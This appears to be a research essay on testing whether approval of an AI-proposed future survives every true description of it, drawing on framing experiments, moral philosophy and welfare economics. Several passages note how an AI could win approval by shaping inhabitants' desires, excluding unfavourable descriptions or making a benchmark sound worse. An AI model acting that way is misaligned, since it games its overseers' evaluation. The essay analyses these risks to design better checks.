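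The dispute affects how to interpret a failed test. If Bermúdez or Sher and McKenzie are right, both descriptions may be faithful and the reader may be reasonable in judging them differently, so designers cannot exclude a framing merely because it reverses the verdict. Lau's argument raises a doubt about using one-sided descriptions at all. A fresh reader who sees only "murdering the king" judges murder, all else being equal, rather than the whole act. Under the veto, disliking that one aspect is then enough to reject the future. However, a reader who is told only about the throne never learns that the act involves murder.

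### One percent of 10 billion people

A future might have 10 billion people, of whom 1 percent suffer severely and the rest live well. We could describe it as one where "99 percent live well" or one where "100 million suffer severely".

| Condition | "99 percent live well" | "100 million suffer severely" |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence is true | Met | Met |
| Nothing decisive is missing | Not met if severe suffering is decisive, since the other 1 percent might only be bored | Not met if good lives are decisive, since the 100 million might be the whole population |
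| Emphasis matches size | Nearly met if size means the number of people | Not met by number of people, but met if severe suffering outweighs any number of good lives |
| The evaluator can understand it | Doubtful, since a reader may not realise that 1 percent is 100 million people | Doubtful, since few readers can picture 100 million people |
| It does not alter or overwhelm the evaluator | Met | Met by the bare sentence, but perhaps not by a film of the victims |

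Only the first condition gives a clear answer for both descriptions, and it admits both. How much emphasis suffering should get depends on values. Suppose one person's severe suffering deserves k times as much space as one person's good life. The share of the description devoted to suffering should then be k/(k + 99). If k is 1, suffering gets 1 percent of the text. If k is 99, it gets half, and if k is 1,000, it gets 91 percent. Choosing k is a moral judgement about how bad suffering is, and applying a proportionality rule requires that judgement.

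Combining the two removes the worst omissions: "Of 10 billion people, 9.9 billion live well and 100 million suffer severely." But the good news still comes first, and Leong and colleagues mention evidence that giving both halves of a statistic tends to produce relatively favourable evaluations. The sentence also does not specify who suffers. The same 100 million people might suffer severely all their lives, or everyone might do so in turn, for about ten months of an 80-year life. Many people would judge these futures very differently.

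### The power to write the rules

Suppose an evaluator scores a future 0.85 when it is described as "99 percent live well" and 0.25 when it is described as "100 million suffer severely", with a threshold of 0.6. A strict rule might ban any total given without the size of the population. That would exclude the second description, and unless the rule also excluded the first, the future would pass because a true but unfavorable description had been removed. Admitting only a sentence that combines the two would treat both sides alike, but the verdict would then depend on a single official description, and the test would no longer check whether approval survives a change of description.

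Loose rules, by contrast, allow any true description, so a critic can make almost any future sound terrible. For example, "Parents in this world still murder their children" is true of almost any future with 10 billion people, including one with far fewer murders than today.

Whoever writes the rules for which descriptions count can therefore influence the verdict without changing the future or persuading the evaluator. A company that wants its AI's plan approved benefits from excluding unfavorable descriptions as confusing or manipulative, while an opponent of the plan benefits from admitting them.

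Bernheim and Rangel propose a partial safeguard for pruning. Analysts label a doubtful situation provisionally suspect, and anyone who disagrees can check how the conclusions change when it is put back. Designers could likewise publish the verdict with and without each disputed description, and the reason for excluding it. In this example, people would learn that the future passes only if designers exclude a sentence about 100 million victims, and they could judge that exclusion for themselves. Somebody would still have to decide which verdict the AI acts on.

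## Methods for generating the descriptions

Admissibility rules can only sort descriptions that somebody has written. If nobody writes the description that would have made people refuse a future, that future passes by default. The table below lists seven ways to produce descriptions, from least to most demanding, using the example of the country where machines do almost all the paid work and one agency sets everyone's income.

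| Method | Example | Fault in a verdict it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Income" becomes "allowance" | The evaluator reacted to a word | Any fact the original left out |
| Reordering | The lack of court review moves from the last sentence to the first | A first impression decided the verdict | Omitted facts, and loaded words that stay loaded in any position |
| Changing the time horizon | "Everyone can pay this month's rent" or "One agency will set incomes for decades" | The evaluator ignored early or late effects | Who gains and who loses |
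| Changing concreteness | "Everyone can afford medical care" becomes "A roofer pays for a hip operation and still has the rent" | The evaluator approved an abstraction without picturing it | How common the pictured case is |
| Stressing different values | "Nobody fears losing their home" or "Nobody can bargain over what they live on" | The evaluator considered only one value | Values missing from the designers' list |
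| Changing the narrator | A former carpenter or a clerk at the agency tells the story | The evaluator took one person's side | People for whom nobody writes an account |
| Searching for the lowest score | Keep whichever rewording lowers the score most, then reword it again | A rare combination of words and facts loses approval | Faults outside the facts available to the search |

### How studies produce each kind

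The changes in the middle rows are hard to make without also changing the facts. To vary the time horizon, *Framing Matters* used phrases such as "this week" and "over time", but "this week" is false if the effect takes years. To make an option more vivid, it changed "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading", which adds a consequence.

To produce descriptions that emphasize different values, a model listed two or three perspectives from which each option looked defensible. It matched each perspective to one of ten basic human values, such as security or tradition, and rewrote the scenario to bring out that value. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a post unsafe for people" in one version and "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another, which leaves out the harm.

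Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how changing the narrator affects moral judgments. They had four language models assign blame in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Small edits changed the verdict about as often as repeating the question did, but retelling the story in another voice changed it much more often. The retelling also removed the forum's usual phrases, so the voice may not explain the whole difference. The change of narrator was also mild, because the story still contained only what the original poster knew. An account by the other person in the quarrel would probably differ more from the original.

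Only the search looks directly for the description with the lowest score, and that score determines the result of the invariance test. *Dive into Ambiguity* (2026) used a similar search to make language models state falsehoods, building a tree of rewrites that swap synonyms or add distracting phrases while keeping the meaning. A search for disapproval can find an evaluator's quirks as easily as a future's faults, so every rewrite needs a strict check of its facts. The search also needs far more evaluations than people could supply, so it would have to use a model of the evaluator.

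### A procedure

A working procedure could have five steps:

1. Write a fact sheet, a numbered list of statements about the future with quantities, dates and degrees of certainty.
2. Generate each variant directly from the fact sheet, using all seven methods.
3. Check each variant against the sheet, sentence by sentence.
4. Discard near-duplicates.
5. Record which facts and viewpoints the remaining variants cover.

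In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) used fact sheets to study how language models slant true information. Each of their 160 scenarios had six facts, three for a decision and three against, and at least one of the researchers reviewed each fact. A whole future needs a much longer sheet. Descriptions can reveal only what the people writing the sheet include, so opposed parties could each add to it.

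Each variant should be written from the sheet rather than from another variant, because repeated rewriting loses information. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through a chain of 100 model calls, telling each to share the important parts with the next. On average, fewer than 9 of 26 details survived, and hedges were among the first things lost. In another chain, a text that began with three viewpoints on data privacy ended with fewer than one on average. The instruction encouraged summarising, so plain paraphrasing would probably lose less, but working from the sheet avoids the problem with little effort.

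For the third step, Giannouris and colleagues provide useful measures. They check which facts a text includes, how much space each side gets, which side comes first, whether the numbers survive and whether the wording favours one side. If T⁺ and T⁻ are the amounts of text about favourable and unfavourable facts, the measure of emphasis is:

(T⁺ − T⁻) / (T⁺ + T⁻)

The score runs from −1, when all the text is about unfavourable facts, to 1, when all of it is about favourable ones. When the researchers gave models a goal such as raising enrolment, the models seldom dropped unfavourable facts. They more often put favourable facts earlier and chose kinder words, for example describing a maximum cost as "just $8,900". A check for omissions alone would miss most of these changes. Framings are supposed to differ in emphasis, so a lopsided score isn't a reason to discard one. But if every framing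 leans the same way, the set needs others that lean the opposite way.

A second language model can do some of the checking. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) used one to decide whether a reworded claim still answered the same yes-or-no question as the original. About 97% of claims reworded to sound authoritative passed, compared with 81% of those reworded to suggest a consensus. The check allowed rewordings to add information that supported the framing, which is too lenient here because "most people agree" is a new factual claim. *Framing Matters* used a stricter filter that scored how well each variant preserved the facts and also discarded variants that openly argued for an option. The invariance test should drop the rule against arguing, because that rule would exclude many hostile descriptions.

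To find near-duplicates, designers could adapt a method from a 2026 paper by Yao. *More Is Not More* extracts the separate opinions from each text, converts each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups opinions with similar lists. Such a filter might treat the "income" and "allowance" versions as duplicates, although the difference between them may change the verdict. Designers should therefore keep a few deliberate rewordings and filter only the variants meant to add new content.

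Designers have a reason to filter the descriptions, because each extra one gives an inconsistent evaluator another chance to refuse by accident. If that happens for one description in 20, a future that deserves approval has an 87% chance of at least one refusal across 40 descriptions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this noise by repeating the same question unchanged, and designers could do the same before attributing a refusal to the framing.

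For the last step, a grid with a row for each fact and a column for each variant would show which facts appear in no variant, or only in flattering ones. Viewpoints need a similar grid, but choosing its rows is harder.

### Inhabitants and outsiders

*Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* is a forum post about terrible futures whose faults nobody could explain to us. In a comment on it, Kaj Sotala, who writes about risks from AI, distinguished bad worlds that violate their own inhabitants' values and make them suffer from those that violate only our values, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where most people are happy but the society suppresses individuality and promotes superficial pleasures.

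An honest inhabitant's account should reveal suffering, but Huxley's contented citizens would have little to complain about. Only an outsider is likely to object to what they have lost. Sotala doubts that such a world is a hell and calls its value low but positive. The invariance test rejects both a disappointing world and a world of torture if an outsider scores them below the threshold.

Sotala adds that getting to a Brave New World might involve great suffering if people had to adapt against their will. Their contented descendants might not mention this suffering, and an outsider who looks only at the finished society might not either. So the set of descriptions also needs an account from someone living through the change.

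Contentment is weak evidence that a life is good, because people can become content by adapting to their circumstances. A fox in a fable decides that some grapes are sour because it cannot reach them. The philosopher Jon Elster used this story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form in response to what is available to them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thought people form them unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. If only satisfied desires count, fencing off the grapes does not make the fox worse off, because it no longer wants them.

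Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes Elster's objection that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry that deprived people learn to want little, so their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. An AI seeking approval from a future's inhabitants might find it easier to shape their desires than to give them good lives.

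Some adaptation is healthy. A dancer who takes up teaching after an injury may come to love it and be glad of the change. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to separate good ones from bad. That test fails if someone else has also shaped the appraisal, as Huxley's rulers do. An inhabitant's account should therefore include how the contentment arose. Readers need to know whether people are aware of other ways to live, whether they can leave, and whether anyone who benefits from their contentment helped produce it.

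Outsiders have adapted to their own world, and may reject a future only because it is unfamiliar. A devout peasant in 1400 who read an accurate description of modern Denmark might reject it because so few people go to church. Designers could add an explanation of the strange practice to the description, or ask the outsider who would be worse off. If the outsider can't name anyone and the objection fades on rereading, unfamiliarity is a likely cause. But an outsider who objects to Brave New World may not name anyone who feels worse off either, so requiring every objection to identify an unhappy victim would exclude the objections that only outsiders can raise.

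### Writing accounts for people who do not exist yet

The inhabitants of a proposed future cannot write their own accounts of it, so someone else has to imagine what they would write. Language models can help list whose accounts to include. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) describes a system that takes a proposed use of AI, such as deciding whether someone needs surgery, and lists its stakeholders, including doctors and patients. The system then assesses the risks from each stakeholder's viewpoint.

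Yao put 100 open-ended questions to seven models and found that a single sentence giving the model an occupation produced most of the available gain in variety of opinions. Adding a name, age, race and location did not consistently help, and telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

Varied opinions may still differ from those of real people. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) compared models' feedback on proposed US federal regulations with comments from the public. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched real comments. Most models agreed most with government commenters, covering up to 68% of their claims, and least with labour unions, covering as little as 26%. Giving the models personas did not remove the skew. Leaving out unions' objections would be a serious omission when describing a future where machines do most jobs.

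*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) based its personas on real survey answers instead of demographics. On the future of energy, 29 sets of answers formed five clusters, the smallest with one member. A sample chosen by age or income could easily have missed that cluster. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that role-play cannot replace lived experience, and that the people affected must be able to correct a model's account of them. The people of a distant future can't do that yet. The nearest substitutes are people who live somewhat similar lives today, such as pensioners who depend on a state income or craftspeople whose trade has been automated.

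### Harsanyi, Rawls and Scanlon

Moral philosophy offers three models for choosing viewpoints, and each suggests a different way to combine the scores. The economist John Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone in a society. If uᵢ is the utility of person i, and there are n people, the observer's expected utility is:

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Ben_West (2020), in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, quotes Harsanyi's 1955 conclusion that rational impersonal preferences must follow the mean of individuals' utilities. For the invariance test, this suggests sampling inhabitants at random and averaging their scores. A commenter on the post summarises Sen's objection that Harsanyi based utility on choices between gambles and never showed that it measures well-being.

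Harsanyi's observer knows everyone's desires and is ignorant only of which person they will be. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a thicker veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, people behind this veil also do not know anyone's particular desires or their society's history, because existing desires may be products of injustice, as racial prejudice can be. They compare social positions by goods that almost any life needs, such as rights, opportunities and income. This deals better with adaptive preferences, because people who have been conditioned to feel content with few rights or opportunities are still counted as having few.

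Rawls argued that people behind the veil should choose as if an enemy would assign their place in society, which leads to maximin. He did not recommend maximin for most decisions, only for those where probabilities are unknown, the safest option guarantees an acceptable life with little to gain beyond it, and the alternatives could turn out intolerable. An irreversible choice of future may meet these conditions. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, objected that maximin would force us to discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fairly well off, healthy or talented.

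Lara Buchak's weight-ranked utilitarianism gives extra weight to people who are worse off, so it falls between the two, much as a soft minimum does. Weithman argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that Buchak's defence relies on an untenable version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that T. M. Scanlon's contractualism judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People object one at a time and on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one serious one. Each objection resembles a veto, except that it fails if every alternative would burden someone else more, a comparison that the invariance test does not include.

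Suppose each person scores their own place in two possible futures. In future A, 99% of people score 0.95 and 1% score 0.35. In future B, everyone scores 0.62. Harsanyi's mean favours A, by 0.944 to 0.62, and maximin favours B. Scanlon's approach compares the objections of individuals. Each person who scores 0.35 in A loses 0.27 if A is chosen over B, and each of the others loses 0.33 if B is chosen. If the size of the loss determines the strength of an objection, A wins, and it would still win if the percentages were reversed. If being badly off also strengthens an objection, B may win. Only B passes the invariance test with a threshold of 0.6.

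All three models combine the positions of different people, but the invariance test also varies the wording for each person. Designers could treat the two kinds of variation separately, for example by taking the lowest score among the wordings of each person's account and then averaging across people.

Scanlon also limits which viewpoints count, by considering what people in a given position generally have reason to want. For example, warnings about hazardous waste would tempt someone called Curious to visit the site. Curious would be safer if officials removed the waste in secret, but contractualists set this objection aside because people generally have reason to want warnings. It is harder to dismiss the objection of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and rejects modern life. Flying puts Jeb at risk without any benefit in return, and the objection rests on a considered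 way of life. The set should therefore include descriptions from the viewpoint of rare ways of life that people have thought through, but not one for every personal quirk.

When someone speaks also matters. In another example, a careful driver accidentally kills Bob, who had benefited from cars for years. In hindsight, Bob has a strong objection to allowing cars, but beforehand he might reasonably have accepted the small risk. Almost every future fails if accident victims can veto it, but readers may never learn what an accident is like if only people who have not yet had one can speak. One compromise is to have someone who faces the risk describe both how likely the accident is and what it would do to them.

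### Beings who cannot speak and people who may never exist

A commenter on the hellworld post imagined a world in which only animals, or people unable to speak, feel suffering far worse than any on Earth. Everyone else lives normally, so every inhabitant who could write an account might approve. Scanlon suggests that trustees could consider principles on behalf of animals. A trustee's account also avoids attributing human thoughts to a chicken, but it can mention the pain only if the fact sheet includes evidence of it, such as the animals' behaviour or physiology. Utilitarians reply that cruelty to animals is wrong because of the pain, not because a trustee could object. Their objection matters less for the invariance test, which requires only that someone report the pain.

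People who exist only in some futures raise a different problem. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined Mary, who chooses to have a child in winter because a summer birth would be slightly inconvenient. The winter child has serious ailments but a life worth living. In summer, Mary would have had a different, healthier child. The winter child cannot easily complain, since they would otherwise never have existed, and the healthier child cannot complain because they were never born. Inhabitants may likewise approve of a poor future because no other future would have contained them. Parfit would let existing people object on impartial grounds, which is another reason to include outsiders who compare futures. Commenters on Ben_West's post point out that Harsanyi's theorem does not settle such cases because it assumes a fixed population.

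### How many viewpoints are enough

Designers could keep adding viewpoints until no new objections appear. *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (2023) kept prompting models for further perspectives in this way and found that it took two people to match a model's variety, but it did not compare the results with the opinions of a real population. A model that runs out of objections may only have reached its own limits, and results from Spangher and colleagues suggest that much would still be missing.

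Changing the source may help more than asking the same one again. Yao found that single answers, repeated interviews and group discussions between simulated people produced largely different opinions. With two sources, a method that ecologists use to count animals can give a rough estimate of how many objections both have missed. If one source finds 20 objections, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The two lists contain 25 different objections, so about five are missing. The estimate assumes that the sources work independently. Two language models trained on similar text will tend to find the same objections and overlook the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. Pairing a model with people whose present lives resemble those in the proposed future should give a better estimate.

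## Formal results: what agreement across framings can rank

The economists Bernheim and Rangel rank options only by choices that stay the same across framings, so their method closely resembles the invariance test. They also prove how much this method can rank, which shows what agreement across descriptions of a future could establish.

### Choices that no framing reverses

Let C(X, d) be whatever a person is willing to choose from a set of options, X, under a condition, d, such as a framing. An option x is "unambiguously chosen" over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y while x is available:

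x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

If a third option is available, the person may choose it instead of x, as long as they never choose y.

Suppose an evaluator compares three futures for a country where machines could do almost all the paid work. In future a, machines do the work and one public agency pays everyone an income. In b, people keep a two-day working week and live on their wages. In c, machines do the work, their owners keep the proceeds, and most people are poor. From best to worst, the evaluator ranks the futures a, b, c under a framing that stresses security, and b, a, c under one that stresses independence.

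| Futures on offer | Choice when the framing stresses security | Choice when it stresses independence |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b |
| a and c | a | a |
| b and c | b | b |
| a, b and c | a | b |

The evaluator never chooses c when a or b is available, so a P* c and b P* c. The choice between a and b depends on the framing, so P* does not rank them. An AI could use this evidence to rule out c, but not to choose between a and b.

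Each framing in this example produces a complete ranking and applies to every set of futures. Bernheim and Rangel prove that in such cases P* ranks x above y exactly when every framing does.

### No cycles, but some gaps

A cycle in the ranking would let an AI make a series of apparent improvements and end up where it started. P* cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it did, with x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, and so on up to xₙ P* x₁, and suppose the person were offered all n options at once. For each option, the set would contain another that is unambiguously chosen over it, so the person would choose none of them. This is impossible because the person must choose something.

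The proof assumes that the person always chooses something and that the evidence covers every finite set of options. Bernheim and Rangel show why the second assumption matters with a person who chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from all three. Here a P* b and b P* c, but P* does not rank a and c, because the person chooses c from the pair and a from the full set. P* therefore need not be transitive. Without the choice from all three, P* would rank a over b, b over c and c over a, which is a cycle. An AI that only asks people to compare two futures at a time therefore has no guarantee against cycles.

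### The most that choice alone can rank

A criterion overrules choice if it implies that someone who chose y from a set would have done better with another option in that set. P* never does this, because x P* y requires that the person never chooses y while x is available.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion with this property ranks more than P* does. If a criterion ranks x above y and P* does not, then the person chose y in some situation where x was available, and the criterion overrules that choice. In the three-futures example, ranking a above b overrules what the evaluator chose when the framing stressed independence, and ranking b above a overrules the other choice. A designer who wants a fuller ranking must therefore justify disregarding some of the evaluator's choices, for example by showing that the evaluator misunderstood a description.

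Never overruling a person's choices can leave them worse off. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, give the example of someone deciding whether to drink. Alcohol is worth 1 and abstaining 0, while being drunk is worth −2 and being sober 0. If the person treats their state as fixed, alcohol looks better by 1 whether they are drunk or sober, so they choose it in both states and P* ranks it first. But drinking makes them drunk, which leaves them at −1, while abstaining would have left them at 0. Readers could make the same mistake about a future that changes its inhabitants' moods or desires, if they judge it as though their own state of mind would stay the same.

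### Adding framings removes rankings

x P* y holds only if the person never chooses y in any situation where x is also available. Adding a framing adds situations, so it can remove a ranking but never create one. If a third framing led the evaluator to rank the futures a, c, b, then b P* c would no longer hold, and only a P* c would remain. A fourth framing that ranked c first would remove that too.

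Requiring more framings to agree can quickly reduce the number of pairs that can be ranked. Suppose each framing independently has a one in ten chance of reversing the usual order of a pair. Two framings agree on the pair 82% of the time, but ten all agree only 35% of the time. Bernheim and Rangel warn that over all conceivable choice situations, inconsistencies might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". They recommend removing some situations first, but the ranking then depends heavily on which ones are removed.

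Extra framings do no damage if they fall between ones already included. Bernheim and Rangel consider a person whose valuation of a bundle of goods shifts with an irrelevant number they have just seen. A similar model for futures would be:

value = freedom + d × security,

where d is how strongly the framing stresses security. Let future x have 5 units of freedom and 6 of security, and let y have 6 and 3. If d runs from 0.5 to 2, then x wins by 8 to 7.5 at one end and by 17 to 12 at the other. Because value changes in a straight line with d, x also wins everywhere in between, and checking the two extremes is enough. If d could fall to 0.2, y would win there by 6.6 to 6.2 and the ranking would disappear. Real descriptions differ in more than one respect, so finding the extremes would be harder.

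Bernheim and Rangel also show that if inconsistencies are small, P* is close to the ordinary ranking of a consistent person. How much of the ranking we lose by requiring agreement therefore depends on how often real people reverse their choices, which is an empirical question.

### Ways to keep more rankings

One way to recover some rankings is to use only choices from pairs. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently developed a similar framework in *(A, f)*, where f is the frame. They rank x above y if the person chooses x from the pair under every frame. In an example that Bernheim and Rangel adapt from an experiment, someone takes strawberry jam when few flavours are on offer but takes nothing when there are thirty. P* cannot rank strawberry jam and nothing, because the person has chosen each while the other was available. The pairwise relation ranks the jam higher. Relying on that ranking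 assumes that simple choices are the better guide, and ruling out cycles requires further assumptions about how choices from pairs relate to choices from larger sets.

Salant and Rubinstein also show that looking only at agreement can discard information about a person's values. In one example, a person multiplies each option's value by the number of advertisements for it and chooses the option with the highest total. Any option can win with enough advertising, so agreement across all levels of advertising ranks no option above another. Yet an observer who knew how many advertisements each option had could work out the person's values. In another example, a person notices options in a fixed order and chooses the best of the first few. Agreement then ranks a above b only if a is both better and noticed earlier. An AI that recorded which framing produced each verdict could therefore learn more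 than one that recorded only whether the verdicts agreed.

A more ambitious method finds the complete ordering closest to a person's choices. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) count how many available options an ordering places above the chosen one, then average this count over all the choices. The closest ordering has the lowest average. In one of their examples, with illustrative percentages added, 45% of the observations are choices of x from {x, y} and 45% are choices of y from {y, z}. In another 5% the person chooses y from all three options, and in the last 5% z from {x, z}. The closest ordering is x, y, z, which treats the two rare choices as small mistakes. P* ranks z above x, because the person never chose x while z was available. The two methods can therefore rank the same pair in opposite orders, as well as differ in how complete their rankings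 are.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method recovers a person's true preferences if, for every pair of options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one across the sets containing both. Several standard models of random error meet this condition. The condition can fail when people overlook good options, and would fail if most of the framings favoured the worse future. In the three-futures example, a and b tie when the evaluator sees both framings equally often. If 60% of the choices come from the framing that stresses security, the closest ordering becomes a, b, c, so whoever decides how often to use each framing can decide which future comes first.

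### Using people who do not switch

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, need only one choice from each person, so no description can affect how someone reads the next. In their example, a company wants to use its customers' data, and 40% of customers allow it when they must opt in, compared with 65% when they must opt out.

Goldin and Reck assume that the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, that the policy does not change what customers prefer, that customers who would choose the same way under both policies prefer what they choose, and that making an option the default never leads anyone to reject it. Under these assumptions, the 40% who opted in would also have shared their data under the opt-out policy, and the 35% who opted out would also have refused under the opt-in policy. So 75% of customers are consistent, and 53% of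 those (40 out of 75) prefer to share. The preferences of the other 25% are unknown, so between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer sharing.

If we drop the assumption that the default pulls everyone the same way, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. Most people could then prefer an option that loses under both framings. Suppose 40 people out of 100 choose a future only under the first framing, a different 45 choose it only under the second, and 15 never choose it. The future loses both votes, but all 85 people whose choice depends on the framing might prefer it. Some people react against an argument that persuades others, so the assumption seems less safe for a hostile description of a future than for a default setting.

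The people who choose consistently across framings may also be unrepresentative. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol. If everyone makes the same mistake under every framing, the method misclassifies the mistake as a preference.

Other economists try to recover the preferences of people who switch by modelling how framing distorts their choices. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, do this for people who settle for the first satisfactory option and for people who make small errors in assessing options. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that, under one model of limited attention, price changes can reveal which of two options is better for a person. Such methods can rank options that P* leaves unranked, but only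 if the model is right.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, doubts that choices can show which model is right. Suppose someone splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty. They might be happier if somebody else imposed a split that gave them everything. Asking whether they want this does not help, because saying yes would make them feel guilty too. They would make the same choices whether or not they would enjoy the imposed split, so an AI acting for them could not learn from those choices which outcome would make them happier.

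### From comparisons to approval

All these methods compare options, whereas the invariance test is used to decide whether a future is acceptable. Bernheim and Rangel count an option as optimal within a set if nothing else in the set is unambiguously chosen over it. The absence of cycles guarantees that any finite set contains such an option. Adding framings removes rankings, so more options become optimal, but it also gives each future more chances to fail the invariance test, so fewer pass. If the framings conflict badly enough, every future on offer can be optimal in Bernheim and Rangel's sense while none passes the test.

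The framings also differ in that one condition covers all the options at once in Bernheim and Rangel's framework, while each future has its own descriptions in the invariance test. Suppose x scores 0.7 when a description stresses its costs and 0.9 when it stresses its benefits, and y scores 0.6 and 0.8. Then x scores higher if both descriptions stress costs or both stress benefits. But y scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.7, if x's description stresses costs and y's stresses benefits. A ranking is more likely to hold across descriptions if designers match them, but they cannot always do so. For instance, a former carpenter's account has no counterpart in a future where carpenters keep their jobs.

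Designers could turn approval into a comparison by choosing a benchmark future, such as the continuation of present conditions. A proposed future would pass if the evaluator chose it over the benchmark under every framing. Cycles would not matter, because every comparison would be with the same benchmark. But if present conditions were terrible, a slightly less terrible future could pass. The benchmark would also need a description, so an AI that could not make its own proposal sound better might still get it approved by making the benchmark sound worse.

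## Formal comparison: worst case, average and rules in between

Requiring agreement across framings often leaves two futures unranked. An AI that has to choose between them needs a rule for combining many approval scores into one. Economists and statisticians have studied such rules, including the invariance test's rule of taking the lowest score, since the 1950s, mostly for decisions that depend on an unknown state of the world. Their results apply here by analogy, with framings in place of states. The analogy is imperfect because only one state turns out to be true, while all the admissible framings of a future are true together.

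### The formulas

Suppose a future receives scores a₁ to aₙ under n admissible framings. Let a₍₁₎ be the lowest score, a₍₂₎ the second-lowest, and so on up to a₍ₙ₎, the highest.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Minimum | a₍₁₎ |
| Mean | (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n |
| Quantile at share p | a₍ₖ₎, where k is p × n, rounded up |
| Mean of the worst share p | (a₍₁₎ + … + a₍ₖ₎) / k, with the same k |
| Hurwicz's rule | h × a₍ₙ₎ + (1 − h) × a₍₁₎ |
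| Soft minimum | −(1/β) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−β aᵢ)] |

Banks measure risk with the quantile and the mean of the worst share, which they call value at risk and conditional value at risk. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines value at risk as the loss that a portfolio will not exceed with a chosen probability, usually 90%, 95% or 99%. Conditional value at risk is the average of the losses beyond that point. For approval scores, a low score corresponds to a large loss.

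In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the weighted average of the highest and lowest scores. The weight on the highest score is h, which is between 0 and 1.

In the soft minimum, exp(−β aᵢ) is larger for lower scores, and the difference grows with β. The soft minimum approaches the mean as β approaches 0 and the minimum as β grows. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) proves both limits for the same formula with the signs reversed, because it studies losses. For small β, the soft minimum is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance of the scores, so if two futures have the same mean, the one whose scores vary more across framings ranks lower. Risk theorists have used the formula since 1972 under the name entropic risk, according to *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024).

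### Three futures under ten framings

Future A scores 0.9 under nine framings and 0.1 under the tenth. Future B scores 0.6 under all ten. Future C scores 0.8 under eight and 0.4 under the other two. The threshold for approval is 0.6.

| Rule | A | B | C | Highest | Reaches 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | A | A, B, C |
| Second-lowest score (quantile at 20%) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A | A, B |
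| Soft minimum, β = 5 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.64 | C | B, C |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B | B |
| Hurwicz's rule, h = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B | B |

Each future comes first under at least one rule, although the scores stay the same. Ranking by the second-lowest score favours A because it leaves out A's one very low score. A would still score 0.90 under this rule if that framing had scored 0. C has two bad framings and the rule leaves out only one, so C comes last even though its worst framing scores much higher than A's.

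The soft minimum ranks A first when β is below about 2.9, C first from there to about 6.9 (including at β = 5), and B first above that. The mean of the worst share ranks B first when it covers the worst one or two framings and A first when it covers three or more, so it never ranks C first.

### Where worst-case reasoning comes from

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the maximin rule into statistics. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, he adapted it from John von Neumann's theory of games by treating uncertainty as an opponent who wants the decision to turn out badly. Wald thought it generally reasonable when the probabilities do not exist or are unknown to the experimenter.

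*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) makes the rule more flexible. Gilboa and Schmeidler start from an experiment suggested by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn can explain this, because it would have to make both black and red less likely than one half. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value over that set. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms follows this rule.

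For framings, the probabilities become weights, which might represent how much attention each description deserves. If Q is the set of weightings that designers consider reasonable, the combined score is:

the minimum, over all q in Q, of q₁a₁ + … + qₙaₙ.

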